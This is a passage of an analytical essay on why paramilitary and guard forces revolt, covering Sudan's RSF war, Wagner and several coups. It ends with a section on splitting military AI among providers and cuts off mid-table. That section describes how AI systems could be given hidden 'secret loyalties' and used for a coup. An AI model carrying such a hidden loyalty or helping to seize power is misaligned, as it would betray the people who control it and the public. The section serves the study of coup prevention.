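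The army rewarded Hemedti with concessions that strengthened the RSF. In July 2019 the military council headed by Burhan removed the article of the RSF Act that placed the force under the Armed Forces Law, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan dissolves paramilitary RSF, abolishes its controversial law* (2023). A month later Hemedti became deputy head of the Sovereign Council, a body of officers and civilians that was to govern until elections. These concessions were more credible than a promise because they left him with the means to defend himself, but they also gave the army a rival it could no longer dissolve by decree.

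Hemedti then tried to become a national politician. He paid civil servants' salaries and courted tribal leaders, but the RSF's alleged part in a massacre of protesters in Khartoum on 3 June 2019 ruined his standing with the civilian movement. A peace agreement in 2020 brought former Darfur rebels into the government. He hoped to lead them as a bloc, but some sided with the army and others acted independently.

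On 25 October 2021 Hemedti joined Burhan in a coup against the civilian half of the government. Craze and Makawi call this "the path of least resistance" for a man who had failed to find other allies. The army backed the coup because civilian rule threatened its businesses, including more than 200 companies under the defence ministry. Hemedti soon publicly called the coup a mistake and moved closer to the civilian parties, some of which hoped he could supply the troops they lacked.

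Hemedti changed sides for the third time in April 2023, turning against the army. The first two times, the RSF and the army had carried out coups together, against Bashir and then against the civilian leaders. With both out of power, the two forces had no common opponent left, and each was now the main obstacle to the other.

### Two years or ten

On 5 December 2022 Burhan, Hemedti and a group of civilian parties signed the Framework Agreement. It provided for a civilian government and a single professional army, but left the merger of the RSF to later talks. At those talks, a workshop in March 2023, the army demanded that the RSF be absorbed quickly. Press reports at the time said the army wanted the process finished in two years and the RSF wanted ten. The final signing was due on 1 April, then on 6 April, and never happened.

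The two sides also disagreed about command. The army wanted the RSF placed under Burhan, the army's commander-in-chief, while the RSF wanted to answer to a civilian head of state during the merger. A ten-year merger under a civilian would have left Hemedti with his units and someone to appeal to against the generals, whereas a two-year merger under Burhan would have left him with neither.

Craze and Makawi write that quick absorption would have been "the death knell for the RSF, and Hemeti knew it". Hemeti faced a pure commitment problem. The army's impatience was also reasonable, because the RSF had grown more than tenfold since 2014 and nobody could tell how strong it would be after ten more years as a separate force. GIGA adds that integration would have removed the only substantial coup risk that Burhan faced.

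A compromise of five or six years would not have removed either fear, because no one could guarantee the terms. The civilian parties had no troops. The United Nations had ended its peacekeeping mission in Darfur at the end of 2020 and had only a political mission left. Foreign governments pressed both generals to sign by a deadline, but none offered to protect whichever side kept its word. Craze and Makawi call the agreement "overly formal and underthought" and say that both forces used the negotiations to gather militias, politicians and foreign backers for the war they expected.

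The RSF was still bargaining over its timetable when the fighting began, whereas Wagner had faced a fixed date in July 2023. A revolt evidently does not require an agreed deadline; here it was enough that each side could see where the talks were heading.

### Who fired first?

In the second week of April the RSF sent troops to Merowe, a town north of Khartoum with a large military airport where Egyptian forces were present. On 13 April the army said the RSF was moving troops in Merowe and Khartoum without the army's approval. Both sides reinforced Khartoum while mediators tried to calm them.

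Fighting broke out in the capital on the morning of 15 April. The RSF said the army had surrounded and attacked its camp at Soba, in the south of the city, while the army said the RSF had attacked its positions. In a third version, the people responsible were Islamists from Bashir's old government, who hated Hemedti for his part in its fall and stood to lose from a return to civilian rule. Craze and Makawi regard the question of who started the fighting as unresolved.

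GIGA analysed satellite images from that day and located the first battles around the airport, the army's headquarters, the presidential palace and broadcasting buildings. Those are the usual targets of a coup, and the RSF's speed in reaching them suggests that it had a plan ready. The images do not show who fired first, and the RSF may have prepared its plan because it expected an attack. Two days later the foreign ministry declared the RSF a rebel force and, as Dabanga reported, blamed the "intransigence" of its leaders for the failure of every attempt at integration.

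How we classify the event depends on who struck first. If Hemedti did, he attempted a coup that turned into a war, but if Burhan did, the army attacked a rival before that rival could grow stronger. The theory of commitment problems allows for both, so the outbreak of this war alone is not a strong test of it.

### Why one commander was not enough

In April 2023, Sudan's army and the RSF were both formally under Burhan, as chairman of the Sovereign Council and supreme commander. He had told an army audience in December 2019 that the RSF was part of the army, according to Dabanga's *Rapid Support Forces are an integral part of the Sudanese army* (2019). Five months earlier, the council he then led had exempted the RSF from the army's law.

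A shared commander can settle a dispute between two forces only if both accept him as a judge. Bashir had stood above the army, the RSF and the intelligence service, and could play them off against one another. After 2019 his powers passed to a council whose chairman, Burhan, also led the army, so the RSF now had to take orders from the head of its rival. The dispute over absorbing the RSF into the army was largely about how much more power Burhan would have over it. His position was also open to challenge because it rested on the 2021 coup.

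Burhan's authority did not reach inside the RSF either. Hemedti chose its officers, recruited its men and decided who went abroad to earn foreign wages. Burhan could move an RSF unit only if Hemedti passed on the order. The shared command linked the two forces only through the relationship between the two men, so nothing held them together once it failed.

Burhan still had the power to punish the RSF, and he used it after the war began. Sudan Tribune lists the steps. The government announced the RSF's dissolution on 17 April 2023 and suspended its salaries. Burhan froze its bank accounts on 14 May and removed Hemedti as his deputy on 19 May. In September he repealed the RSF Act, and the central bank ordered the seizure of funds belonging to 22 companies. A senior RSF official replied that Burhan had no legal right to disband the force. By November the RSF controlled most of Darfur.

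Cutting off salaries might have worked against the RSF in 2014, when it had no other large source of money. By 2023 the RSF could replace the state's support with plunder and foreign help. Cutting them off before the war would also have been risky, because Hemedti would probably have seen it as the start of forced absorption into the army.

The RSF proposed a civilian head of state as commander, who would have been more neutral but would have had no troops except those of the two forces he was supposed to restrain. Sudan's experience suggests that a common commander prevents war only if he is independent of both forces and has some means of enforcement that neither controls. Bashir was independent of both, and clashes between them stayed small while he ruled, but he had no means of enforcement once they agreed to act against him.

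### The war to late 2026

Neither side could win quickly in Khartoum. The RSF moved easily through the streets, but many of its men had never been in the city before and had few supply lines. The army bombed residential districts, killing many civilians, but did not dislodge the RSF. Burhan's government moved to Port Sudan on the Red Sea. On 18 December 2023 the RSF took Wad Madani, the main city of the farming region south-east of the capital. GIGA concluded soon afterwards that the city's capture had "cemented the prospect of a full RSF victory".

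That judgement proved wrong. The army retook Wad Madani in January 2025 and Khartoum that spring. The RSF then concentrated on El Fasher, the last major city in Darfur that the army held. It broke in on 26 October 2025 after a siege of about eighteen months, and its fighters killed large numbers of civilians over the following days. Nobody has a reliable count, and estimates range from several thousand to tens of thousands.

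By November 2026 much of the fighting had moved to Kordofan, between Darfur and the capital, and neither side appeared close to winning. The Rio Times' *Sudan Army Claims New Gains in Kordofan* (2026) reports that the army claimed to have captured a series of towns there, without independent confirmation. Hendawi's *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (2026) describes slow army advances in the west and small RSF gains in the south-east.

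The National's *Talks with RSF on transition to civilian rule in Sudan* (2026) gives the most recent figures for displacement and hunger. The death toll is far less certain.

| What was counted | Date of figure | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, whole country | January 2024 | 12,000–15,000 | GIGA |
| People displaced | January 2024 | More than 10.7 million | GIGA |
| People displaced | November 2026 | More than 14 million | The National |
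| People facing hunger | November 2026 | Nearly 20 million | The National |
| People needing emergency shelter and household aid | November 2026 | About 15.4 million | The Rio Times |

The early death toll was almost certainly much too low. In January 2024, United Nations experts estimated that 10,000 to 15,000 people had died in the West Darfur city of El Geneina alone, where the RSF and allied militias attacked the Masalit, a non-Arab people. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine later estimated that about 61,000 people died from all causes in Khartoum state during the first fourteen months of the war, about 26,000 of them violently. In 2024 an American envoy gave a figure of as many as 150,000 deaths nationwide, but this was a rough guess. The displacement figures are more reliable, although running totals may include people who have since gone home.

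Both sides have committed serious crimes. The United States declared in January 2025 that the RSF had committed genocide. In late October 2026, UN investigators described RSF drone strikes on civilians in the city of El Obeid, and arrests and torture there by the army's security cells. The National reports evidence that the army used chemical weapons and kept a secret stockpile.

#### Foreign arms

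The RSF's supporters supplied it across Sudan's long western and southern borders. According to GIGA, Wagner sent anti-aircraft missiles, ammunition and other cargo from Libya, Chad and the Central African Republic. Wagner's help seems to have ended by early 2024, after Prigozhin's death. Khalifa Haftar, who controls eastern Libya, supplied fuel and weapons. GIGA also names the UAE as a supplier, which the UAE denies. In June 2023 Ugandan officials found weapons on a plane from the UAE that was supposed to be carrying aid to Chad.

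Small Arms Survey's *Arsenal Upgrades* documents at least eight models of portable anti-aircraft missile in RSF hands since the war began, including recent types not previously seen outside government control. These missiles weakened the army's greatest advantage, its air force. The army also has foreign help, notably from Egypt. It had long bought weapons from Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and China, and before the war its arms factory in Khartoum was partly Iranian-owned.

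#### Two governments and more parallel forces

The RSF and its allies announced a rival government in April 2025 and set it up that July and August (Diarra, 2026, *Sudan Paramilitary Allies Demand Neutrality*). The rival government's capital is Nyala, in South Darfur. Other countries still treat Burhan as Sudan's de facto ruler. In June 2026 Hemedti ordered the creation of a "new national army" from the RSF and allied rebel groups (The National, 2026, *Sudan's Dagalo orders creation of new national army*).

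Burhan meanwhile became dependent on new parallel forces. His allies include former Darfur rebels, Islamist brigades, tribal militias and the Sudan Shield Forces, whose leader defected from the RSF in 2024. A decree of 18 August 2025 placed all of them under the army's command, according to Africanews' *Sudan's Burhan reshuffles military amid war and political strain* (2025). On paper, they now have the same commander as the army, as the RSF did in 2023. Many of these groups keep their own leaders and recruits, so if the army wins, it could quarrel with them over absorption as it did with the RSF.

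#### Talks without a guarantor

The RSF publicly accepted a truce proposal in November 2025, but the army did not sign. Burhan insists that the RSF first leave the cities and gather in designated parts of Darfur. On 6 October 2026 he again ruled out negotiations, while the United States was pressing for a 90-day humanitarian truce. The UN planned to meet the RSF and its allies before Christmas. Their political alliance met five international bodies in Addis Ababa on 25 November.

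The commitment problem that helped start the war also makes it hard to end. In allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), Sergey Eledinov cites the political scientist Barbara Walter's argument that an armed group's weapons are its only guarantee that the other side will honour a deal. The American envoy has said that neither general has a future in the country, which gives both less reason to disarm. The most active mediators include Egypt, which supports the army, and the UAE, which the army accuses of arming the RSF, so each side has reason to expect that a guarantor drawn from them would favour its enemy.

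Even a settlement between the two generals might not hold. Craze and Makawi concluded in January 2025 that the RSF would have little ability to keep a ceasefire, because it had recruited many groups by letting them loot. Commanders who live off looting lose that income when the fighting stops.

### How far the RSF met the five conditions

The RSF had its own income and weapons, but it was less self-sufficient than its reputation for gold suggests. The state paid much of its budget until the war, and the RSF shared some weapons stocks with the army, which it looted once fighting began. Craze and Makawi observe that when Khartoum turned against Hemedti, he could "substitute Khartoum with Abu Dhabi". Being able to replace the state's support in time was what mattered, and Prigozhin had no other source for the shells that Russia's defence ministry supplied.

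Personal loyalty was strong at the centre of the RSF, where Hemedti's brother Abdelrahim was second-in-command and their clan supplied many of the fighters, but it weakened as the force grew. Besides the commander who left to lead the Sudan Shield Forces, another senior figure, al-Nour al-Qubba, defected to the army in April 2026. Neither defection broke up the RSF, so a force can start and sustain a war with much weaker loyalty than its first recruits had.

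The threat to absorb the RSF into the army was credible and came before the war. Unlike Wagner, the RSF also had troops close to the palace, the airport and the army's headquarters, so it could fight for the capital from the first hour, though this was not enough to win there.

Evidence about Hemedti's expectations is thinner. He had worked with the UAE since 2015 and with Haftar for years, but the deliveries that GIGA describes came after April 2023, so they do not show that anyone had promised him help in a war. There is also no good evidence that he expected army units to stand aside. The RSF therefore clearly met the conditions on income, absorption and location, largely met the one on personal loyalty, and partly met the one on expectations.

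As with Wagner, this match is only weak support, and comparing the RSF with its own past is more informative. By 2017 it already had men loyal to Hemedti, foreign income and troops in Khartoum, yet it still served Bashir. The army tried to gain control of it through the RSF Act, but the final wording left Hemedti his autonomy, and he did not revolt. The large change before April 2023 was that the army seriously demanded to absorb the RSF. This suggests that the demand triggered the revolt and that the other conditions made it feasible. The threat of absorption cannot explain why Hemedti betrayed Bashir in 2019, when he seems instead to have joined the side he expected to win.

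In January 2020, members of the intelligence service's armed branch, which the new government was disbanding, mutinied in Khartoum over their severance pay. The army and the RSF suppressed them within a day. Like the RSF later, the mutineers faced the loss of their force, but they had no foreign patron and far fewer men, and they mainly wanted money.

### Ethnic, economic and foreign causes

Many accounts of the war give counterbalancing a small role. They start with the fact that people from the Nile Valley have dominated the state since independence, and with the poverty of regions like Darfur. Army officers and Khartoum politicians looked down on Hemedti as an uneducated outsider, and some called him a foreigner from Chad. Their contempt probably made the army's promises even harder to believe. Ethnic hatred also explains much about who was killed, above all the Masalit.

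It explains less well why the two forces fought each other in 2023. Hemedti and Burhan had worked together across the same ethnic and regional divide in Yemen and in the coups of 2019 and 2021. Many of the worst conflicts in Darfur in 2013 were between Arab militias. After the war began, each side also formed alliances across these lines, such as the RSF's with the rebel leader Abdelaziz al-Hilu.

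Money better explains what was at stake. The army had its companies, and Hemedti's family had gold, livestock and contracts in the Gulf. But the two sides had shared the country's wealth for years, so money alone doesn't explain why they went to war. The plan to abolish the RSF as a separate force gave them a reason to think the sharing would not last.

Foreign support explains the war's length better than its beginning. Without outside weapons, the RSF would have found it much harder to replace the salaries and supplies it lost in 2023. Patrons may also have made Hemedti more confident before the war, but he became useful to the UAE only because the Sudanese state had given him a force to hire out. Small Arms Survey's *A History of Outsourced Violence* (2025) describes the RSF, Wagner and Haftar's forces as products of states that outsourced their fighting, and notes that such groups seek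 power within a state rather than trying to abolish it.

The parallel force deserves a central place in explaining the war mainly because of the form the war took. Sudan had suffered wars over region, ethnicity and resources for most of its independent history, but these were mostly fought between the state and rebels in outlying areas. In 2023, two of the state's own forces fought over the capital. This required a second force with its own command, recruits and money, large enough to survive the army's first attack. The army and the RSF governed together for most of the four years after Bashir's fall, so Craze and Makawi go too far in calling it "perhaps inevitable" that his rival security organs would turn on each other without him.

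Even if Bashir had built the RSF only to fight rebels in Darfur, not to guard against a coup, it could have grown just as large and resisted a merger just as fiercely. The war is therefore stronger evidence of the danger of keeping a second army, and of trying to abolish it without a guarantor, than of the danger of building one to check the first.

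## Other forces that revolted, and forces that stayed loyal

Wagner and the RSF are well known because they revolted. Most guards, gendarmeries and militias serve for decades with little attention abroad, so two revolts cannot show how often parallel forces turn on the state, and they are not much better evidence of why. Suppose 20 of 400 parallel forces have revolted, and 15 of those 20 had their own income. To judge whether income made revolt more likely, one would also need to know how many of the 380 loyal forces had it.

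| Loyal forces with their own income | Revolts among all forces with their own income | Revolts among all forces without it |
|---|---|---|
| 95 of 380 | 15 of 110, or 14% | 5 of 290, or 2% |
| 285 of 380 | 15 of 300, or 5% | 5 of 100, or 5% |

Both rows include the same 20 revolts. In the first row, forces with their own income are about eight times as likely to revolt as forces without it, while in the second, the two groups are equally likely to revolt.

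Adding loyal forces to the comparison reduces this selection problem but does not remove it. Historians write mostly about loyal forces that faced a coup, because an untested guard leaves them little to study. Comparing a force's loyal years with the year it revolted can be more informative, because much about the force stays the same.

### Guards that turned on the government

Burkina Faso's Presidential Security Regiment had protected Blaise Compaoré, who ruled for 27 years until an uprising removed him in October 2014. The regiment had about 1,300 of the country's roughly 10,000 soldiers and most of the country's weapons, and its base was just behind the presidential palace, according to Crisis Group's *Burkina Faso’s Troubled Legacy of Dictatorship* (2015). The army had long resented the regiment's large budget. On 14 September 2015 a reconciliation commission called for the government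 to dismantle the regiment, according to Fox News' *Burkina Faso reconciliation body says elite military unit should be disbanded*. Two days later the regiment detained the interim president and members of his government. General Gilbert Diendéré, Compaoré's former military chief of staff, took power and told Reuters that the proposal had triggered the coup.

The guard's leaders had other motives too. An electoral law passed in April barred many of Compaoré's allies, including Diendéré's wife, from running in the October elections. Some senior guard officers were also suspects in the investigation of President Thomas Sankara's 1987 murder, and lawyers were due to receive the autopsy results the day after the coup. The guard had faced the threat of disbandment before. Quarrels over its future had caused crises in December 2014 and in February and July 2015, and each had ended in a compromise.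 The commission's report made the threat more official, but the guard's leaders had these other reasons to act, so we cannot tell how much the report mattered on its own.

The coup lasted a week. Crowds protested, army units marched on the capital, and the guard shot dead 14 protesters and bystanders, according to Amnesty International's *Burkina Faso no amnesty for soldiers who killed unarmed civilians*. The interim president returned to office on 23 September, and his government dissolved the guard two days later. Ecofin Agency's *Burkina Faso dissolution of the Presidential Security Regiment* says political parties had demanded the dissolution since Compaoré's fall, but the authorities had lacked the courage to order it. On 29 September the army stormed the guard's barracks, and DW (2015) reported that its men surrendered and handed over their weapons. Many of them then joined the regular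 army. As with Wagner, the state absorbed the force only after the force had revolted and lost.

Niger's presidential guard overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023. Its commander since 2011, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, had helped to stop a coup in March 2021, days before Bazoum took office. Bazoum then cut the guard from 2,000 to about 700, according to ADF Magazine's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023), although Africa Confidential's *A coup foretold but not averted* (2023) still put its strength at 2,000 a week after the coup. He also began to examine its budget. Crisis Group's *The Attempted Coup in Niger* (2023) reports that he had recently signed a decree retiring six generals and that, according to people close to him, another removing Tchiani was being prepared.

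Bazoum lived inside the guard's compound, so Tchiani could detain him on 26 July by surrounding his house. The presidency announced that the army and the National Guard were ready to attack. The heads of the security forces met for hours and decided not to, because a battle would have split the armed forces and might have killed the president. They then joined the junta.

Tchiani seems to have prepared for this. VOA's *Analysts*, a Reuters account based on 15 interviews, says that he had sounded out a few commanders and waited until large numbers of troops left for Diffa, a 20-hour drive from the capital. If true, this is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that a commander checked whether other forces would stand aside. But the claim comes from two unnamed people who spoke after the coup had succeeded.

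McCullough and Sandor (2024), in *Briefing*, doubt that coordination among officers explains the result. About 350 guards began a blockade that at first looked like a mutiny. In McCullough and Sandor's account, the leaders won over the rest of the military by promising to correct the campaign against insurgents and expel French troops, which soldiers believed everyone else would support. This explanation still depends on what soldiers expected of one another, but gives a popular cause more weight than private agreements.

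The two guards had similar reasons to revolt, and each was the best-armed force in its capital. In Burkina Faso, people opposed the coup with large protests and a strike, and the army finally moved against it too. In Niger, only a few hundred people demonstrated for Bazoum, and the army switched to the guard's side. A threat to a guard may therefore help explain why it attacks, but it is not much help in predicting whether the guard will win.

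We can also compare Niger's guard in 2021 with the same guard in 2023. It had the same commander and the same position beside the president, but the cuts and the threat to Tchiani's job were new in 2023. However, the president had also changed. In 2021 Tchiani was protecting a handover arranged by Mahamadou Issoufou, the president who had made him a general. He may have been loyal to Issoufou all along and never to Bazoum, although Crisis Group found little evidence that Issoufou was involved in the coup.

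### Forces that fought each other

The Dominican general Elías Wessin also changed sides. In 1962 he helped stop the armed forces secretary from overthrowing a civilian council. According to Time, he led a bloodless coup a year later against the elected president, Juan Bosch, after Bosch refused to ban the Communist Party and demanded Wessin's resignation. *Hope Denied* (Gleijeses, 2014) attributes the coup more broadly to the generals' and upper class's fear of Bosch's reforms and his campaign against corruption.

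By 1965 Wessin was the main supporter of the new civilian leader, Donald Reid Cabral. He ran the CEFA, which was nominally a training centre but in practice a separate force ten miles from the capital, with 2,000 soldiers and all three dozen of the country's tanks. Early that year Reid purged officers who had clashed with Wessin, which persuaded others to join a plot to restore Bosch. The plotters commanded about 2,300 soldiers and expected to put Wessin on a plane out of the country as Bosch flew in. When they revolted on 24 April, the air force chief assured Reid of his loyalty while negotiating with the rebels. Wessin knew of these talks and did nothing, and Reid fell the next day.

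The fighting began only when the rebels insisted on bringing Bosch back. Air force planes attacked the presidential palace, and Wessin's tanks tried to enter the capital but met rebel soldiers and armed civilians. American troops landed on 28 April, and a four-month stalemate followed.

De Bruin compares this coup with the bloodless one of 1963. The strongest commanders were on the same side in 1963, so nobody with tanks had a reason to resist. Wessin did have a reason in 1965, because he faced exile, but he had not protected the ruler he was supposed to defend. The air force also fought, although it was not a counterweight. One of its colonels told the rebels that Bosch's return would threaten its interests because it had helped to overthrow him. An ordinary service can therefore also fight because it fears what a new government would do.

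In South Sudan, the fighting began inside a single force, the presidential guard. On 15 December 2013 its soldiers in Juba started shooting at one another, mostly Dinka loyal to President Salva Kiir against Nuer who supported his dismissed vice-president, Riek Machar. Kiir accused Machar of attempting a coup, which Machar denied. The African Union's commission of inquiry concluded that the evidence did not point to a coup and that the fighting grew out of confusion over an alleged order to disarm the guard's Nuer members. Government soldiers then killed Nuer civilians in the capital, army units elsewhere defected, and the war lasted until a peace agreement in 2018. Since 2006 the army had taken in thousands of militiamen, many of them Nuer, without breaking their ties to their old commanders, so rival forces remained inside the army and had a side to join when the guard split.

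### Loyal counterweights

In Kenya, junior members of the air force seized air bases and the national radio station in Nairobi on 1 August 1982. Army units and the General Service Unit, a militarised branch of the police, defeated them within about a day. President Daniel arap Moi then disbanded the air force and stayed in office for another twenty years. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin treats Kenya as a case in which counterbalancing affected the outcome. The case shows that a counterweight such as the General Service Unit can stay loyal in combat. It is weaker evidence that Moi would have fallen without one, because most of the army also resisted and the rebels were low-ranking airmen with few ground troops.

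Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone survived an attempted coup by his army commander in 1971 with the help of troops from neighbouring Guinea. He then built up the Internal Security Unit, a Cuban-trained force he favoured over the army. According to Powell, Stevens also purged soldiers whose loyalty he doubted and recruited from two favoured ethnic groups, the Limba and the Temne, regardless of competence. He retired in 1985 after seventeen years in power and handed over to the head of the army, so he probably no longer saw the army as his main danger. But the army he had weakened could not stop the rebellion that began in 1991.

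In Ghana, a counterweight to the army stayed loyal to the ruler but still helped to bring him down. President Kwame Nkrumah expanded his presidential guard, gave it Soviet weapons and moved it out of the army's control. In 1965 he also dismissed the army's two most senior generals. Officers complained that the guard had better equipment and conditions than their own men, and in February 1966 the army and senior police officers overthrew Nkrumah while he was travelling in Asia. The guard fought at the presidential compound for several hours before it surrendered. Its privileges were probably one of several causes of the coup, since the economy was also failing and coup leaders have good reason to present their motives as professional grievances.

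De Bruin compares Ghana and Sierra Leone with Cuba and Mali in the 1960s. The two rulers who succeeded, Stevens and Fidel Castro, created militarised police. Nkrumah created a presidential guard, and Mali's Modibo Keita, whom the army overthrew in 1968, created a popular militia. Police may offend soldiers less because they do a different job. But a comparison of four countries is too small to separate the effect of the type of force from that of other differences. For example, only Castro had the advantage that his own revolutionaries had replaced the old army.

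### Iran's two armies

Iran has kept two parallel armed forces since 1979. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini created the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps to defend the revolution, partly because he distrusted the army inherited from the Shah. In July 1980 the government uncovered a plot by military officers to overthrow it. The Guards grew from a militia into a force with its own army, navy, missiles and construction companies. From 1979 to the end of 2025, the Guards never attempted a coup against the supreme leader or fought a war against the regular army.

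This peace fits poorly with the bargaining model, in which an army should attack a rival that is growing quickly. The Guards grew fastest in the 1980s, when the army had the most reason to stop them. But the government had purged the army's officers after the revolution, and from September 1980 the army was fighting Iraq. A coup would have left the army facing both Iraq and the Guards, consistent with McMahon and Slantchev's argument about inherited enemies.

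Iran also differs from Sudan in ways that should matter. Its supreme leader commands both forces without personally leading either, while Sudan's Burhan led one of the two rivals. The supreme leader also appoints the Guards' commander, and Khomeini's successor, Ali Khamenei, replaced three commanders between 1997 and 2019 without resistance. When Israel killed the head of the joint general staff, a Guards officer, in June 2025, Khamenei gave the post to a regular army general. Hemedti, by contrast, had built the RSF around himself and his family, and nobody could have replaced him by decree.

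Iran's government also avoided a full merger of its two forces, which Sudan attempted and failed to carry out. After the war with Iraq, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who became president in 1989, wanted to merge the Guards and the army. The state merged the two ministries that supplied them but kept their commands separate. We do not know whether the Guards would have fought to prevent a full merger. They have used threats, though. During student protests in 1999, 24 of their commanders warned President Mohammad Khatami in a letter that their patience was running out. Khatami was elected and did not command the Guards, so the letter put pressure on the government without challenging the supreme leader.

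Iran did complete one merger in 1991, when it combined the revolutionary committees, armed neighbourhood groups that had kept order since 1979, with the police and the gendarmerie. The committees lost their separate command but did not revolt. They had only light weapons, and many of their members received posts in the new force.

### The cases against the five conditions

Several entries in this table are judgements based on little evidence, especially those about personal loyalty and expectations. Niger's guard appears twice because it behaved differently in 2021 and 2023.

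| Force | Own income and supplies | Personal loyalty to the commander | Threat of absorption or disbandment | Troops near the seat of power | Expected others to stand aside, or foreign help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner, Russia, 2023 | Partly | Largely | Yes | No | Largely | Mutiny, ended by a deal |
| RSF, Sudan, 2023 | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes | Partly | War with the army |
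| Guard, Burkina Faso, 2015 | Partly | Largely | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Coup, reversed in a week |
| Guard, Niger, 2023 | No | Partly | Partly: cuts, and the commander's dismissal | Yes | Yes | Successful coup |
| CEFA, Dominican Republic, 1965 | Partly | Partly | From the rebels, not the ruler | Yes | Unclear | Stood aside, then war |
| Guard, South Sudan, 2013 | No | Yes, but to rival leaders | Disputed order to disarm some members | Yes | Unclear | Split, then war |
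| Guard, Niger, 2021 | No | Partly | No | Yes | Unclear | Loyal, helped stop a coup |
| General Service Unit, Kenya, 1982 | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Loyal, coup failed |
| Internal Security Unit, Sierra Leone, to 1985 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Loyal, ruler retired |
| Guard, Ghana, 1966 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Loyal, army's coup succeeded |
| Revolutionary Guards, Iran, 1979–2025 | Yes | No | Merger proposed, then dropped | Yes | Unclear | Coexistence |

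Being near the seat of power does not distinguish the forces that revolted from those that stayed loyal. In ten of the eleven cases in the table, the force was near the seat of power, and the exception, Wagner, revolted. Location does affect what kind of revolt is possible. Tchiani only had to surround a house in his own compound, while Prigozhin had to drive for most of a day.

Independent income does not reliably distinguish the forces that revolted from those that stayed loyal either. Niger's guard depended on a budget that the president could cut, and it still overthrew him. Iran's Guards have had their own businesses for decades and have not revolted. Income probably matters more in a long war than in a coup, which may be over before a funding cut has any effect. The RSF needed money and weapons to survive the loss of state support, while Niger's guard had the army on its side within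 two days.

Personal loyalty looks more promising, because it was stronger in most of the revolts. But soldiers show loyalty to their commander most clearly by following him against the state, so it is hard to observe in a force that never revolts. Some of Kenya's police might have followed a popular commander if he had turned on Moi. A fairer measure would be who appoints the commander and how often he is replaced, because researchers could record both before any revolt. By that measure, Khamenei's three replacements would count as evidence of control, and Tchiani's twelve years in one post would count as a warning.

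The threat of absorption or disbandment best distinguishes the forces that revolted from those that stayed loyal. Wagner, the RSF and Burkina Faso's guard all faced it before they revolted, and Niger's guard faced a milder version before its coup. No ruler was seriously trying to abolish any of the loyal forces. The timing also fits, since both the RSF and Niger's guard had served for years before the threat appeared.

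Niger fits only if the condition covers threats to the commander's job as well as threats to the survival of his force. Bazoum was shrinking the guard, but nobody reported a plan to abolish it. This wider condition is plausible, since the commander decides whether to revolt, and it also covers Wessin in 1963. But it is a much weaker predictor of revolt, because rulers often dismiss guard commanders and most of them leave without revolting.

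A force's expectations about how other forces will respond seem to explain whether a revolt succeeds better than they explain the decision to revolt. Burkina Faso's guard attacked without knowing what the army would do and lost, while Tchiani in Niger apparently found out what the army would do before he acted, and won. There is almost no evidence about what loyal forces expected, because researchers rarely ask commanders who never rebelled whether they thought a revolt would succeed.

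### How little eleven cases can prove

The link between threats and revolt or war depends heavily on how we count two cases. If we accept the disputed order in South Sudan as a threat, the government threatened the force before five of the six revolts and wars, and before none of the five cases of loyalty or coexistence. By a rough calculation, a match this strong would occur by chance about one time in 77 if threats were unrelated to the outcomes. If the order was only a rumour, the probability rises to one in 22. If we also add Iran's revolutionary committees, which lost their separate command without revolting, it rises to about one in eight.

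Even one in eight is too favourable. The calculation treats the cases as a random sample, but they are here because political scientists and journalists found them interesting, and two rows describe the same guard. Testing five conditions also makes a chance match more likely. If the conditions were independent of one another, at least one would reach the one-in-22 level by luck about a fifth of the time. The coding was also not blind to which forces had revolted. After a revolt, journalists look for the commander's grievances and usually find some, but newspapers may never report a merger plan that a loyal force accepted.

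Reverse causation is also possible, because a president who suspects his guard of disloyalty has good reason to shrink it. Bazoum may have tried to remove Tchiani because he no longer trusted him. In that case, leaving the guard alone might only have delayed the coup, although the attempt to remove Tchiani probably still determined its date.

Several cases do not fit the pattern. Wessin let Reid fall even though Reid had just purged the army in Wessin's favour. Like Hemedti in 2019, Wessin abandoned a ruler who was already losing. Paine's model of standing aside explains both betrayals better than fear of absorption does, and a ruler cannot prevent such betrayals by promising to leave the force alone. Ghana does not fit because all five conditions describe the parallel force. The guard there stayed loyal, and the army it was meant to check removed the president.

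## Proposals to divide force among AI systems, and which causes of revolt would carry over

Every commander in these cases needed people to follow him, and every ruler relied on people who might not defend him. Replacing soldiers with AI systems could remove much of that dependence. A government that does this has to decide who builds the systems, whose orders they obey, and whether any one person can direct them all.

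The most detailed proposal is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025. It concerns both AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and robots and drones that can fully replace soldiers.

### Two rules with different aims

Two of the report's recommendations would divide military force. One is that governments procure military AI from several independent providers, and the other is that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup.

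The rule about providers is meant to limit secret loyalties. A secret loyalty is a disposition deliberately hidden in an AI system to serve someone other than its controller, the person or body whose orders it is built to obey. The report's main concern is that the head of a leading AI company could have each generation of the company's internal systems build the loyalty into the next, until it reached the systems that design or pilot weapons. If each provider supplies only part of the force, one provider's treachery should not be enough for a coup. The report calls this division of supply "balance of production". It adds that having several weapons makers is not enough if they all rely on the same company's AI, so the AI used to design and pilot the weapons must also come from different projects.

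Davidson explained the reasoning in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, an interview about the report. He knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged a coup with its own weapons. One reason is that a manufacturer would need soldiers to use them, and another is that several manufacturers would have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a market with one dominant AI company would remove the need to collude. The provider rule would make collusion necessary again.

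The rule about control deals with systems that openly obey one person, such as a head of state who formally commands the armed forces. Forethought proposes that orders pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or need the approval of several senior officials, possibly with a judicial veto. Buying robots from five companies would not help if all five built them to obey the president.

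Neither rule is meant to make armed systems deter one another. Counterbalancing needs a second force that will fight the first, whereas balance of production only requires each provider's share to be too small for a coup. But a small share can be enough for a coup if no one else intervenes. The report itself mentions coups by 60 troops in Dahomey in 1967 and by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981, citing De Bruin's book.

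Suppose, for example, that each provider has a 5 per cent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its systems, independently of the others.

| Share of the force compromised | One provider | Three providers with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
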